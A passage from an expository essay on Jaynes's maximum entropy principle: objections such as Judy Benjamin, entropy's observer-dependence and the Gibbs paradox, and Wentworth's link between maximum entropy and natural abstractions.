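However, other weightings can also stay unchanged over time in a particular system. An isolated system conserves energy, so multiplying Liouville's measure by any function of the energy gives another such weighting. The speed of a free particle never changes, so its motion is compatible with medians of 0.5, 0.71 and 0.79. Liouville's measure is special because it stays unchanged whatever the forces are. This gives someone who doesn't know the forces a good reason to use it, but that reason is still about what a person should assume.

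Outside mechanics, the reply soon fails. Words, for example, have no equations of motion. Even a pendulum with friction is a problem for the reply, because every possible motion ends with the pendulum hanging at rest, so any region of states shrinks towards a single point. Liouville's theorem applies again only if we include the molecules of the air and the bearing in the system.

Dice and paint are also made of particles, but applying Liouville's measure to them doesn't remove the need to choose what information to include. In nearly all the microstates that a room's atoms could occupy with the same total energy, the books have burned and there are no dice. To get sensible probabilities for a throw, we would have to add constraints describing the furniture, the die and the person throwing it.

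Jaynes recognized the problem, and in 1968 he proposed a second principle based on symmetry. If a change of viewpoint leaves a problem the same, it should leave the probabilities the same too. For a positive quantity of completely unknown scale, a change of units should make no difference, which gives weights proportional to 1/x. A speed between 0.001 and 1 then has a median of about 0.03. The method works well when people agree on the symmetries, but someone has to decide which changes of viewpoint leave the problem the same.

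### Evidence that can only push one way

Bayesians normally learn by *conditioning*: on observing d, they replace P(h) with P(h | d). This has a useful consequence. Before the observation, P(h) equals the average of the values it might take afterwards,

P(h) = Σ_d P(d) P(h | d),

so nobody can be sure in advance that the evidence will lower a probability.

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued that maximum entropy breaks this rule. *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes* (Friedman, 1973) restates the argument. Take a system with three possible energies, 1, 2 and 3. With no further information, maximum entropy gives each a probability of 1/3. If someone learns that the expected energy is 2.5, the probabilities become 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. If the expected energy is 1.5, they are the same numbers in reverse order. The probability of energy 2 falls to 0.268 in both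 cases, and it falls below 1/3 for every expected energy except 2.

So the probability of the middle energy can never go up and will almost certainly go down. The starting value of 1/3 can equal the average of the later values only if the person was already certain that the expected energy would be 2. For a system in contact with a heat reservoir, this means being certain that the reservoir's temperature is infinite.

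Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, replied that there is no inconsistency, because "the expected energy is 2" and "there is no reason to prefer any state" mean the same thing and so lead to the same distribution. Friedman answered that the two statements are the same only for someone who already accepts Jaynes's rule, since having enough evidence to fix an expected value at 2 is different from having no evidence.

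*The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates* gives a more promising reply, which is that Bayes's rule doesn't apply to a claim about an expected value because the claim describes the distribution in someone's mind, not what happens in the world. This is correct but incomplete. None of the three energies corresponds to "the expected energy is 2.5", but something must have led the person to adopt that value, perhaps a dial reading, which is an event. If every reading they might see would make them lower the same probability, they should lower it before looking.

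### Private Benjamin's radio

Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, found the same difficulty in a story based on the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin's patrol is lost during war games. Her map shows a friendly Blue region and a Red one, each divided into a Headquarters area and a Second Company area. She gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. An officer then radios that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability that she is in its Headquarters area is 3/4. The radio then goes dead. What probability should she now give to being in Blue territory?

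Most people say 1/2, because the officer said nothing about Blue. Minimizing relative entropy gives 0.533. The table shows the answers for other messages.

| Officer's probability of Headquarters, if in Red | Red Second Company | Red Headquarters | Blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 0.117 | 0.351 | 0.533 |
| 7/8 | 0.053 | 0.369 | 0.578 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

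To satisfy the officer's condition, Judy has to move away from even odds within Red. For odds of 3 to 1, this adds 0.131 times the probability of Red to the relative entropy. She can reduce the total by shifting some probability to Blue, and the total is smallest when the ratio of Blue to Red is e^0.131 to 1. Any message except "even odds" raises the probability of Blue, so if Judy knew that such a message was coming, she could feel safer before she heard it.

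Peter Williams, who had defended the rule, pointed to the last row of the table. If the officer says that the probability of Headquarters is 1 given that she is in Red, he has in effect told her that she isn't in the Red Second Company area. Ordinary conditioning on that fact removes one of four equally probable areas and leaves Blue with 2/3. So if the probability of Blue were 1/2 for every other message, it would have to jump to 2/3 for this one. Van Fraassen thought this might be the beginning of a justification for the rule.

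Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, obtained the intuitive answer by treating the message as a fact about the officer. Judy considers all the ways the officer might distribute his probabilities over the four areas, weights them evenly, and conditions on his having odds of 3 to 1 within Red. The probability of Blue then stays at 1/2.

McCutcheon's *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin* applies this model to the extreme case. If Judy learns that the officer's probability for the Red Second Company area is nearly 0, her probability of being in Blue becomes 2/3. If she learns that his probability of Headquarters *given Red* is nearly 1, her probability of Blue becomes 1/2. The results differ because an officer who is almost sure that she is in Blue gives every Red area a probability near 0, whatever the odds within Red.

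But Grove and Halpern acknowledge that this solution needs a reference measure too. If Judy instead put even weights on the squares of three of the officer's probabilities, she would start with a probability of 3/7 for Blue. McCutcheon also finds the even weights unrealistic. These weights make the officer's probability for Blue over 390 times as likely to lie between 0.267 and 0.268 as below 0.001, although any officer with strong evidence that the patrol is in Red would give Blue a probability in the lower range. He expects no exact solution, and argues that in the extreme case the probability of Blue should end up between 1/2 and 2/3.

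The literature remains divided. Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, get 1/2 from Jeffrey's rule, an extension of conditioning to uncertain evidence. Lukits (2014), in *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics*, argues that an intuitive approach supports maximum entropy. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, discusses Anubav Vasudevan's view that the maximum entropy answer reflects a kind of charity, in which Judy assumes that her informant has left out nothing relevant.

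Much depends on what else the officer might have said. If he would have mentioned Blue only to rule it out, his silence about it is evidence that Judy is there. Jaynes could fairly count Judy's beliefs about what the officer would say as part of her information, so two Judys with different beliefs about the radio procedure would have different information. That saves his principle, but the number 3/4 then doesn't state all the information, and a rule that uses only that number will sometimes go wrong. When the evidence is a plain fact, maximum entropy starting from equal probabilities agrees with conditioning. Where the two conflict, Williamson would give up conditioning.

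### From an observed average to an expected one

In the die problem, Jaynes's rule gives a six a probability of 0.347 whether the die averaged 4.5 over 20,000 throws or over two, which is absurd. Someone who starts by spreading belief evenly over the die's possible chances would give a six a probability of 0.19 after two throws that total 9.

The trouble comes from setting the expected value equal to the observed average, a step that van Enk and other critics question. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink argued that Jaynes's justification for this step is unsatisfactory and examined several alternatives. He found that whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning depends crucially on which alternative one chooses.

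Williamson uses an interval instead of a single value. Suppose an event has happened in 750 of 1,000 trials. The 95% confidence interval for its physical probability runs from about 0.723 to 0.777, and maximizing entropy gives the value in that interval closest to 1/2, which is 0.723. This result takes the amount of data into account, but it also depends on the confidence level, and at 99% it is 0.715. Williamson asks for the narrowest interval a person is "prepared to infer", and two people with the same data may be prepared to infer different ones. This part of the answer is therefore opinion-relative by the definitions used here.

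Shalizi, in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, describes a case where the usual step fails badly. In some models of random networks, the quantity of interest is likely to be either high or low and very unlikely to be in between. If the observed value is in between, the usual step can produce a distribution whose average equals that value but under which the value was almost impossible. He also notes that a data analyst usually has all the individual measurements. Using the whole histogram as the constraint just returns the histogram, so an analyst who wants a simpler distribution has to decide which features of the data to keep.

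The step is justified in some cases. Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, shows that the maximum-entropy method arises as an approximation to an ordinary probability model in which the order of the observations doesn't matter. How good the approximation is depends on the model and the amount of data. For the energy of a litre of gas, the expected and actual values differ so little that equating them causes negligible error.

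### Two agents with the same measurements

Suppose two agents know only that a ball's speed lies between 0 and 1, and each can keep one bit about it. The most informative bit records whether the speed is above or below the median. An agent who starts with even weights over speeds draws the line between slow and fast at 0.5, while one who starts with even weights over energies draws it at 0.71. Both have the same data and have applied the rule correctly.

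They also disagree about how much information reaches a distant detector that records only whether the speed exceeds 0.5. The agent who started from speeds calculates 1 bit. The agent who started from energies gives the ball a 3/4 chance of exceeding 0.5, and so calculates 0.81 bits.

Jaynes could say that each agent's choice of starting variable is part of its information, but neither agent learned it from the ball. If they are describing the full mechanical state of a particle under unknown forces, they can both adopt Liouville's measure. If they can measure thousands of similar balls, the observed frequencies will eventually outweigh almost any starting weights. Otherwise, they may keep different summaries. They will still agree that the detector responds only to whether the speed is above 0.5, since this follows from how the detector works and not from the weights.

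## What Jaynes meant by calling entropy anthropomorphic

In the last section of *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965), Jaynes called entropy "anthropomorphic", a description he credited to the physicist Eugene Wigner. He thought that even thermodynamic entropy, as a laboratory quantity, depends on the observer, although thermometers work the same way for everyone, whatever starting weights people prefer.

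Jaynes claimed that entropy measures people's ignorance of the microstate. He also claimed that even thermodynamic entropy is defined only for a chosen set of experiments on an object, so the object alone doesn't have one.

### Ignorance and control

People had linked entropy with ignorance long before 1965. Bawden and Robinson (2014), in *A few exciting words*, quote the chemist G. N. Lewis, who wrote in 1930 that a gain in entropy always means a loss of information and called entropy a subjective concept. They also quote the physicist Richard Tolman, who in 1938 thought it clearer to define entropy through heat and temperature than to call it a measure of ignorance.

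Jaynes gave the idea an exact form. Someone who knows only a gas's large-scale properties assigns probabilities to the possible positions and momenta of its molecules. Let W be the volume of the smallest region of these possibilities that holds 99% of the probability. For a large system, the entropy is very close to k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Choosing 50% instead of 99% would make W enormously smaller, but the change in ln W would be negligible compared with the number of molecules.

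W measures both how much someone guessing the microstate doesn't know and how little control someone preparing the gas has over the microstate. The person preparing the gas can set the same temperature and volume each time they repeat an experiment, but the microstate will be a different one in the region. Jaynes called the lack of knowledge the "subjective" side of entropy and the lack of control the "objective" side, and suggested that the objective side was perhaps more pertinent.

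The entropy of a distribution can still differ from thermodynamic entropy. Chemists' tables give a mole of argon at room temperature and atmospheric pressure an entropy of about 155 J/K, which corresponds to about 27 bits of missing information per atom. If someone learned the exact state of every atom, the entropy of their probability distribution would drop to zero. But an ordinary experimenter who slowly warmed the gas or let it expand could still use the tables to predict correctly how much heat it would take in.

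Among distributions with the measured average energy, only the canonical one has an information entropy equal to the entropy measured in the laboratory. So the laboratory value matches the uncertainty of someone who knows only the usual large-scale quantities.

### One crystal, two entropy functions

Tolman's preferred definition of entropy uses heat and temperature, with no reference to anyone's knowledge. When a body slowly takes in a small amount of heat Q at temperature T, its entropy rises by Q/T. The entropy difference between two states is the sum of these contributions along a reversible path from one to the other. But to specify the path, an experimenter has to say which variables define a state.

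Jaynes's example was a crystal of Rochelle salt, which becomes electrically polarized when deformed in certain ways. In one set of experiments, we work with the crystal's temperature, pressure and volume, and find an entropy function S(T, P). In another, we use its temperature, one component of its strain (how far it has sheared) and one component of its electric polarization, and find a function S(T, e_xy, P_z). If we change the polarization with an electric field while keeping the temperature constant, heat flows in or out and the value of the second function changes, but the first function has no variable for polarization.

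Jaynes concluded that asking for the entropy of the crystal is meaningless before specifying the variables. He wrote that a physical system "corresponds to many different thermodynamic systems".

Jaynes anticipated the reply that each experiment uses only some of the crystal's properties, and that the true entropy is a function of all of them. But the list of properties has no natural end. One could add a magnetic field, then a field that varies from place to place, then separate controls for smaller and smaller pieces of the crystal. If one eventually controlled every atom, each macrostate would contain a single microstate, so W would be 1 and the entropy would always be zero.

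Jaynes has a stronger example than the crystal. If we only warm the crystal, without applying a field or shearing it, both functions give the same change in entropy, so the first could be a special case of the second. A real disagreement would require two people to assign different entropy changes to the same process and both be right.

### The Gibbs paradox

One such process comes from a puzzle about mixing gases. A thin diaphragm divides a box into equal halves, each holding a mole of gas at the same temperature and pressure. Someone removes the diaphragm, and the gases mix.

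If the gases are different, each spreads into twice its original volume. Every molecule has twice as much room, so W doubles once for each molecule, and the entropy rises by

ΔS = nR ln 2,

where n is the total number of moles and R is the gas constant, 8.314 J/K per mole. For the two moles in the box, this is 11.5 J/K. If both halves contain the same gas, the entropy doesn't change.

Gibbs noticed in the 1870s that the entropy increase from mixing two different gases doesn't depend on which gases are mixed. Helium and xenon give 11.5 J/K, and so would two gases with only one barely detectable difference. But if that difference disappeared, the increase would suddenly drop to zero, which is known as the *Gibbs paradox*.

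Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, argued that Gibbs had also explained the paradox. The entropy change measures what it would take to restore the original thermodynamic state. With helium and xenon, it takes work to get all the helium back into one half and all the xenon into the other. With two samples of helium, sliding the diaphragm back in is enough, because each half again contains a mole of helium at the original temperature and pressure, and nobody requires each atom to return to its original side. The entropy change differs sharply between the two cases because people mean different things by "restore", even though the molecules may move in almost the same way.

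Textbooks often say instead that classical physics gets the answer wrong and quantum theory corrects it. If the entropy of N molecules contains the term Nk ln V, doubling the volume available to each molecule adds Nk ln 2, even when all the molecules are of the same kind. The usual remedy is to stop counting an exchange of two identical molecules as a new microstate, on the grounds that quantum particles have no individual identities.

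Jaynes thought quantum theory was unnecessary here. The definition through heat compares only states with the same number of molecules, so it leaves an unknown function f(N) in the entropy of a simple gas:

S = Nk ln V + (3/2)Nk ln T + k f(N)

If we also require that doubling both the volume and the number of molecules doubles the entropy, then f(N) must equal −N ln N plus a constant multiple of N. Jaynes took this derivation from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli. The volume now enters as Nk ln(V/N), and since V/N is the same before and after two samples of helium mix, the entropy doesn't change. The doubling requirement is an assumption, and it fails for systems with long-range forces such as gravity.

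### Two kinds of argon

Jaynes then imagined that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2. They are identical except that A2 dissolves in a rare element called Whifnium, which nobody has discovered yet.

Today's chemists assign zero entropy to the mixing of two samples of argon, and all their measurements agree with this. Even if, by a very unlikely accident, one of them filled the left half of a box with pure A1 and the right half with pure A2, removing the diaphragm would produce no effect the chemist could detect.

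In the next century, chemists have Whifnium and can fill the two halves this way on purpose. They assign the mixing an entropy increase of 11.5 J/K, although every atom might follow the same path as in the earlier accident. According to thermodynamics, if they carry out the mixing reversibly at a constant 300 K, they should obtain work equal to TΔS, or about 3.5 kJ.

They can collect it as follows:

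- They put a movable Whifnium piston next to the diaphragm and remove the diaphragm. A2 passes through the piston until its pressure is the same on both sides, but A1 can't get through.
- A1 therefore pushes the piston towards the far end of the box. As it expands to twice its volume, heat from the surroundings keeps its temperature constant, and it does RT ln 2, or about 1.7 kJ, of work.
- A2 has spread out without doing any work. To use its expansion as well, the chemists need a second piston made of another new element, Whafnium, which lets A1 through and blocks A2. This piston moves the other way and provides another 1.7 kJ.

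A chemist who had never heard of these elements would think the result violated the second law of thermodynamics. The argon begins and ends with the same temperature, pressure and energy, so by the old description it hasn't changed, yet 3.5 kJ of heat from the surroundings has turned entirely into work. The table compares this with letting the gases mix freely.

| Change in entropy (J/K) | Free mixing | Mixing with two pistons |
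| --- | --- | --- |
| Surroundings | 0 | −11.5 |
| Argon, for the ignorant chemist | 0 | 0 |
| Total, for the ignorant chemist | 0 | −11.5 |
| Argon, for the informed chemist | +11.5 | +11.5 |
| Total, for the informed chemist | +11.5 | 0 |

For the informed chemist, free mixing wastes work that could have been obtained. Mixing with pistons is reversible, because pushing the pistons slowly back would use the 3.5 kJ to separate the two kinds of argon and return the heat to the surroundings.

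The informed chemist can be fooled too. Suppose A2 is itself a mixture of A2a and A2b, and a third chemist has two materials that can separate them. The third chemist puts half a mole of A2a in one half of a box and half a mole of A2b in the other. The other two chemists see a uniform gas, but the third can use pistons to get 1.7 kJ of work out of it. Jaynes thought this could go on forever, because a physical system always has more large-scale variables than anyone is observing or controlling.

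He therefore proposed stating the second law more carefully, as the claim that nobody can reproducibly lower the entropy by manipulating only the variables that define it. His proof relies on Liouville's theorem. As with Wolf's die, he advised that an experimenter who sees an apparent violation should look for a variable they have missed.

Whifnium is fictional, but the discovery of isotopes came close to the same situation. In ordinary neon, about nine atoms in ten are neon-20 and nearly all the rest are the slightly heavier neon-22. When a fraction f of the gas is of one kind, the entropy of mixing is

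ΔS = −nR[f ln f + (1 − f) ln(1 − f)],

which comes to 2.7 J/K for a mole with f = 0.9. Separating the isotopes at 300 K therefore takes at least 0.8 kJ of work. Chemists had been measuring neon's properties accurately for years before anyone knew this. Their tables usually still omit the term, because ordinary chemical reactions barely separate isotopes and it cancels out of the calculations.

### Knowledge or variables?

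Jaynes described the entropy of mixing as human information. He used a comparison to fishing to answer the complaint that this would make the entropy subjective. The number of fish a person catches is an objective fact, but it depends on what they know about fish.

The entropy change also depends on having pistons that can separate the two kinds of argon. In the argon example, people gain the knowledge and the pistons at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them changes the entropy. A theorist who correctly guessed today that there are two kinds of argon, but had no such pistons, would still get no work from mixing them.

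Jaynes remarked that after the discovery of Whifnium, chemists can still choose to use only the old variables. They can then go on assigning zero entropy to the mixing of argon, and they will correctly predict every experiment that doesn't involve the new materials. These chemists know about Whifnium, so the zero comes from their choice of variables rather than from ignorance.

McGlynn (2025), in *Reminder of Jaynes’ views on two key issues of Gibbsian statistical mechanics*, interprets the story to mean that the chemists disagree about the entropy change because they are describing two thermodynamic systems, even though there is only one box of argon. McGlynn adds that an experimenter may ignore the difference between the two kinds of argon for lack of knowledge, means or desire. Engineers who use steam tables know that water has properties the tables leave out, but they don't need those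 properties to design a boiler.

This reading also makes sense of Jaynes's contrast between entropy and energy. The microstate fixes the total energy, so two chemists who disagree about it can't both be right. But the thermodynamic entropy depends on how many other microstates share the same values of the chosen variables, and inspecting the atoms can't reveal which variables someone has chosen.

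### Work from gases that look the same

In quantum theory, the sudden drop in mixing entropy that puzzled Gibbs can become gradual. The atoms of two gases may differ only in an internal quantum state, and two such states can overlap, so no measurement can tell them apart every time. According to the review article *Colloquium* (2026), the entropy of mixing per particle then varies smoothly with the overlap, from k ln 2 (0.69k) for fully distinguishable states to zero for identical ones. For two states with an overlap of ½, it is 0.56k.

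*Mixing indistinguishable systems leads to a quantum Gibbs paradox* (Yadin, Morris and Adesso, 2020) challenges Jaynes more directly. In its theoretical model, n particles with spin up start on the left of a box and n with spin down start on the right. (Spin here stands for any internal property with two values.) An informed observer can measure both position and spin. An ignorant observer has equipment that affects only positions, and so can't directly tell the two gases apart.

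If the particles are classical, Jaynes's conclusion holds, and the ignorant observer can extract almost no work from the mixing. But if they are quantum particles in a large and very dilute gas, the ignorant observer can extract almost as much work as the informed one. With a thousand particles on each side, the informed observer finds an entropy increase of 1,386k. The ignorant observer finds about 4k in the classical case and about 1,382k in the quantum case.

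Two particles in two cells are enough to show how position-only equipment can respond to spin. Suppose one cell holds a spin-up particle and the other a spin-down particle. There are two arrangements, up–down and down–up, and to a classical observer without access to spin they look the same: one particle in each cell. Quantum theory also allows combinations of the arrangements, and two of these are

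(up–down + down–up)/√2 and (up–down − down–up)/√2.

The particles then pass through a balanced beam splitter, which mixes the two cells without affecting the spins. If the particles are bosons, such as photons, the first combination always ends up with both particles in the same cell, and the second always ends up with one in each. An observer can therefore identify the combination by counting the particles in each cell, without measuring any individual spin. In optics this is called the Hong–Ou–Mandel effect.

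Yadin and colleagues show that, for a larger number of particles, the ignorant observer can distinguish exactly as many of these combinations as there are arrangements of the spins, and so has as many microstates available as the informed observer. The advantage depends on having many particles. With just one boson on each side, the ignorant observer gets slightly less work from different gases than from identical ones.

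Collecting the work would also be extremely difficult, because the equipment has to respond to a joint property of all the particles. Unless the system has convenient symmetries, building that equipment may be as hard as building a universal quantum computer. An observer who can only count the particles in each cell still gets the classical answer.

In these results, entropy still depends on the observer's abilities, which include using a quantum computer. But the results show that observers can't work out their entropy of mixing just by listing the properties their instruments measure. The ignorant observer has no spin detector, so Jaynes's argument would lead us to expect zero entropy of mixing. Yet the physics of identical particles links spin to position, so equipment that acts only on positions can exploit a difference in spin. We therefore have to specify every operation an observer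 can perform, including joint operations on many particles.

The connection between information and work is also less direct than Jaynes's piston example suggests. In *Explanation of the Gibbs paradox within the framework of quantum thermodynamics*, Allahverdyan and Nieuwenhuizen (2006) found that making the initial states of two substances more alike can sometimes increase the work obtainable from mixing them. They warn against equating that work directly with a lack of information.

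### What stays fixed

The entropy of a distribution chosen by Jaynes's maximum entropy rule depends on someone's information and reference measure. It can change when a person reads a note about a gas, even though nothing happens to the gas.

Thermodynamic entropy is relative to the macrovariables someone chooses to measure and control. Reading a note doesn't change the entropy, but a new piston can, though only if the experimenter adds the quantity it controls to those variables. Entropy is therefore close to being relative to the experimenter's means, because nobody can control a variable they have no means of affecting. Within those means, the choice of variables may depend on the experimenter's goals, as it does for the engineer with the steam tables.

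Once the variables and the permitted operations are specified, the entropy change does not depend on anyone's opinion. Anyone who controls the proportions of A1 and A2 will find that mixing a mole of each raises the entropy by 11.5 J/K. A chemist who believed the figure was 20 J/K would expect 6 kJ of work at 300 K and get no more than 3.5 kJ. A colleague who has never seen Whifnium can calculate the correct figure of 11.5 J/K from a description of the pistons. The starting point of the entropy scale may still be chosen by convention, and so may the function f(N) if the number of molecules never changes, but neither choice affects these predictions.

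Jaynes said that experimenters may choose whichever variables they like, provided the variables have reproducible connections with one another. For example, the volume, temperature and amount of argon in a tank determine its pressure, whichever kind of argon it is, but replacing the amount of argon with the colour of the tank would leave the pressure undetermined.

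## How maximum entropy enters the theory of natural abstractions

A vast number of combinations of atomic positions and momenta are compatible with the same volume, temperature and amount of argon in a tank. Jaynes's rule gives a probability distribution over those details, while the telephone theorem concerns only which summary of them is still available far away. In May 2022 Wentworth connected the two by proposing that, for someone who knows a system's natural abstractions, the distribution over its details should usually have the maximum entropy form.

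### The proposed formula

Let X_L be the low-level state of a system, made up of many variables in a causal graph, and let X_H be the high-level variables, the natural abstractions. The proposal is that

P[X_L | X_H] = (1/Z) P[X_L] exp(−λ(X_H) · Σ_i f_i),

where each feature f_i depends only on one low-level variable and its direct causes. (Wentworth writes a plus sign in the exponent, which just reverses the sign of λ.)

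This is the formula for the die with two changes. The factor P[X_L] replaces the equal weights on the faces as the reference measure. The multipliers λ now depend on X_H and contain all the information X_H gives about the details, since two values of X_H that give the same λ also give the same distribution over the details. So λ, which was a by-product of the calculation for the die, is the abstraction here. For a gas, it would be the inverse temperature.

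If the formula were right, abstractions would be much easier to compute with. An arbitrary distribution over 100 two-valued variables takes about 10³⁰ numbers to write down, while the formula needs only some weights, a few features and their multipliers.

### A hundred atoms

Suppose 100 atoms each have a ground state and one excited state. They exchange energy with their surroundings but don't affect one another, and on average a fifth of them are excited. Let f_i be 1 if atom i is excited and 0 if it isn't, and suppose all 2¹⁰⁰ microstates start with equal weight. An atom is then excited with probability e^(−λ)/(1 + e^(−λ)), which equals 1/5 when λ = ln 4, or about 1.39. Each additional excited atom makes a microstate a quarter as probable.

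Here λ is the energy gap between the two states divided by kT, so at 300 K, λ = ln 4 corresponds to a gap of about 0.036 electronvolts.

Now divide the atoms into two halves of 50. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

P[left, right | λ] = P[left | λ] · P[right | λ],

and someone who knows λ learns nothing about the right half by inspecting the left. Knowing the exact number of excited atoms would be worse for this purpose. If exactly 20 are excited and 12 of them are on the left, the other 8 must be on the right, so given the total, the halves still share about 3 bits.

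For someone who doesn't know λ, each half gives information about the other. Suppose the surroundings are equally likely to be cold, with a fifth of the atoms excited on average, or hot, with two fifths excited. The best guess from one half about whether they are cold or hot is right about 94 times in 100. With 500 atoms in each half, it is wrong less than once in a million guesses.

This case also shows that the factor P[X_L] has to be a fixed reference, such as equal weights, and can't simply be what someone believed before learning λ. If a person is unsure whether the surroundings are hot or cold, the atoms are correlated in that person's distribution, and no formula with one feature per atom can turn it into a distribution with independent atoms.

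### Mixing from layer to layer

Wentworth gave two partial arguments for the formula. One extends the telephone theorem. Let X be the state of some region, and M₁, M₂, … successive Markov blankets around it. Someone who sees only layer n + 1 has to average over what layer n might contain:

P[X | M_{n+1}] = Σ P[X | M_n] P[M_n | M_{n+1}],

with the sum running over the possible contents of layer n. A mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as its components have on average, so the average uncertainty about X can only grow or stay the same from one layer to the next. This is the telephone theorem's falling mutual information seen from the other side.

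The averaging may preserve some quantities. Wentworth argues that these should take the form of expected values, Σ f(X) P[X | M_n], because the new distribution is a linear function of the old one. Everything else should become as uncertain as possible, so the distribution should approach maximum entropy given the preserved averages. This would help explain a puzzle he raised on AXRP: why the distributions in statistics and physics keep turning out to have maximum entropy for given *averages*, when other kinds of constraint are easy to think of.

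The last step is the weak one, because entropy can stop rising before it reaches its maximum. The conclusion could also be true but trivial, since the formula is interesting only when there are few features. For a perfectly reproduced book, the maximum entropy distribution consistent with everything preserved assigns probability 1 to the whole text.

Wentworth himself called the argument hand-wavy, although he had checked the result by computer on small systems. He also noted that the layers form a single line, so the argument cannot show that the features are sums of local terms.

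### Is this Jaynes's maximum entropy?

The mixing argument doesn't require anyone to follow Jaynes's rule, which is advice to a person with limited information. Entropy rises because each layer loses information about the region, and an observer who applies only ordinary probability theory at every layer ends up at the maximum. If the argument worked, it would avoid most of the objections to the rule, including those based on Friedman's three energies and Judy Benjamin's radio message.

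But it needs a source of probabilities in two places. The probabilities P[M_n | M_{n+1}] run backwards, from a later layer to an earlier one. In the copying chain, inferring the original from a copy requires a prior probability for the original as well as the error rate. Suppose the error rate is 0.1 and the first copy is a 0. If both values of the original bit were equally likely beforehand, the probability that it was a 1 is 0.1. If whoever set the bit chooses 1 nine times in ten, the probability is 0.5.

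The prior also determines where the process ends, because the chain eventually loses all information about the first bit, and a very distant copy leaves the reader with the distribution they started with. An even prior has an entropy of 1 bit, the most a single bit can have. The nine-in-ten prior has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which is a maximum only relative to that prior.

Wentworth allowed for this by putting the prior into the formula. He added that it shouldn't matter, since the expected value of ln P[X] ought to be among the preserved quantities anyway. But then ln P[X] is one of the features, so the prior has only moved from the front of the formula into the exponent.

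Ordinary conditioning on an observed average can also produce the exponential form, as in the entropy concentration theorem and, more recently, *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (2025). If all the atoms' microstates start with equal weight and we learn that exactly 20 atoms are excited, the probability that any two given atoms are both excited is 0.038, close to the 0.04 for independent atoms. But the equal starting weights still need a separate justification.

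### When short summaries exist

Wentworth's other argument depends on a theorem from the 1930s about sufficient statistics. A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of data that is as good as the full data for estimating a given quantity. If measurements have normally distributed errors, their mean and variance are sufficient for estimating the parameters of the normal distribution, whether there are a thousand measurements or a million. It is unusual for a summary of fixed length to be sufficient however much data there is. For the Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails, no such summary exists.

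Bernard Koopman, E. J. G. Pitman and Georges Darmois independently found out when such short summaries exist. For independent measurements from one distribution with parameters θ, and under some regularity conditions, there is a sufficient statistic of fixed length only if the distribution belongs to an *exponential family*:

P(x | θ) = h(x) exp(U(θ) · g(x)) / Z(θ).

This has the same form as the maximum entropy formula, with h as the reference measure and U(θ) as the multipliers. The sufficient statistic is the sum of g(x) over the measurements. For the atoms, this sum is the number of excited atoms.

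The reason is fairly simple. By Bayes's rule, the data affect beliefs about θ only through

ln [P(data | θ) / P(data | θ₀)],

where θ₀ is any fixed value chosen for comparison. We can think of this as a curve over the possible values of θ. With independent measurements, the total curve is the sum of one curve per measurement. If D numbers determine the total no matter how many measurements there are, the individual curves must all be combinations of at most D basic ones. For a normal distribution there are two basic curves, and each measurement adds them in proportions x and x².

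The theorem holds only under certain regularity conditions. One reader of *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, the forum post in which Wentworth extended the theorem, noted that the range of possible values must not depend on θ. If measurements are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest one is a sufficient statistic, but the distributions don't form an exponential family. Another reader asked what "dimension" means here, since a contrived mapping can pack many real numbers into one. The theorem therefore has to exclude such mappings, usually by requiring the summary to vary smoothly with the data. The theorem also originally covered continuous quantities, but the states of the atoms are discrete. Jeffreys (1960) extended it to discrete quantities in *An extension of the Pitman–Koopman Theorem*.

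Wentworth's version drops the requirement that the variables be independent and identically distributed. It applies to any causal graph in which each variable has few neighbours, but some variables may not follow the exponential form. According to *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, if the summary has D components and each variable has at most k others in its Markov blanket, there are fewer than k²D of these exceptions. In a circuit of simple logic gates k is 6, so a summary with three components allows fewer than 108 exceptions, a negligible number in a system with billions of variables.

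The theorem is thus another way to derive the same formula. The exponential form follows from the existence of a short summary, and it is a separate mathematical fact that such distributions also maximize entropy. But sufficiency also depends partly on the observer. *KPD is a weak obstruction*, an essay that draws on Jaynes's textbook, cites his remark that different priors can make different aspects of the data irrelevant. In the normal case, for example, someone already certain of the variance needs only the mean.

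The same essay argues that the theorem assumes too much independence. If we replace relative entropy with other measures of the distance between distributions, the solutions still have short summaries but need not be exponential, and can have power-law tails, which are common in nature. The essay's example is a sheet of carbon made of two isotopes, whose area and mass someone has measured. Different measures of distance then lead to the same average composition but to different conclusions about how the isotopes are arranged.

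The two dice gave a small example of this. Maximum entropy made them independent, while minimizing Σ p² made them dependent. *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions* (2022) similarly finds that the special role of exponential families depends on the usual notion of sufficiency. Under some other estimation methods, power-law families have the fixed-length summaries instead.

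### Redrawing one variable at a time

Wentworth used a process called resampling to apply the theorem to abstractions. Starting from a state X⁰ of the whole system, the process picks one variable at random, redraws it from its distribution given all the others, and repeats this many times. Any information about X⁰ that remains in the final state X must have been redundant, since any single variable could be lost and its contribution recovered from the rest.

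The atoms show how this separates the summary from the details. Suppose someone thinks every excited fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and 20 of the 100 atoms are excited at the start. After 100 redraws, about 63 of the atoms have been redrawn at least once, so most of the original details are gone. But the expected number of excited atoms has only moved from 20 to 20.6, and it takes about 5,000 redraws to reach 39. In general, the details last for about n redraws and the excited fraction for about n²/2. (For someone who already knows λ, each redraw ignores the other atoms, so the fraction is lost as quickly as everything else.)

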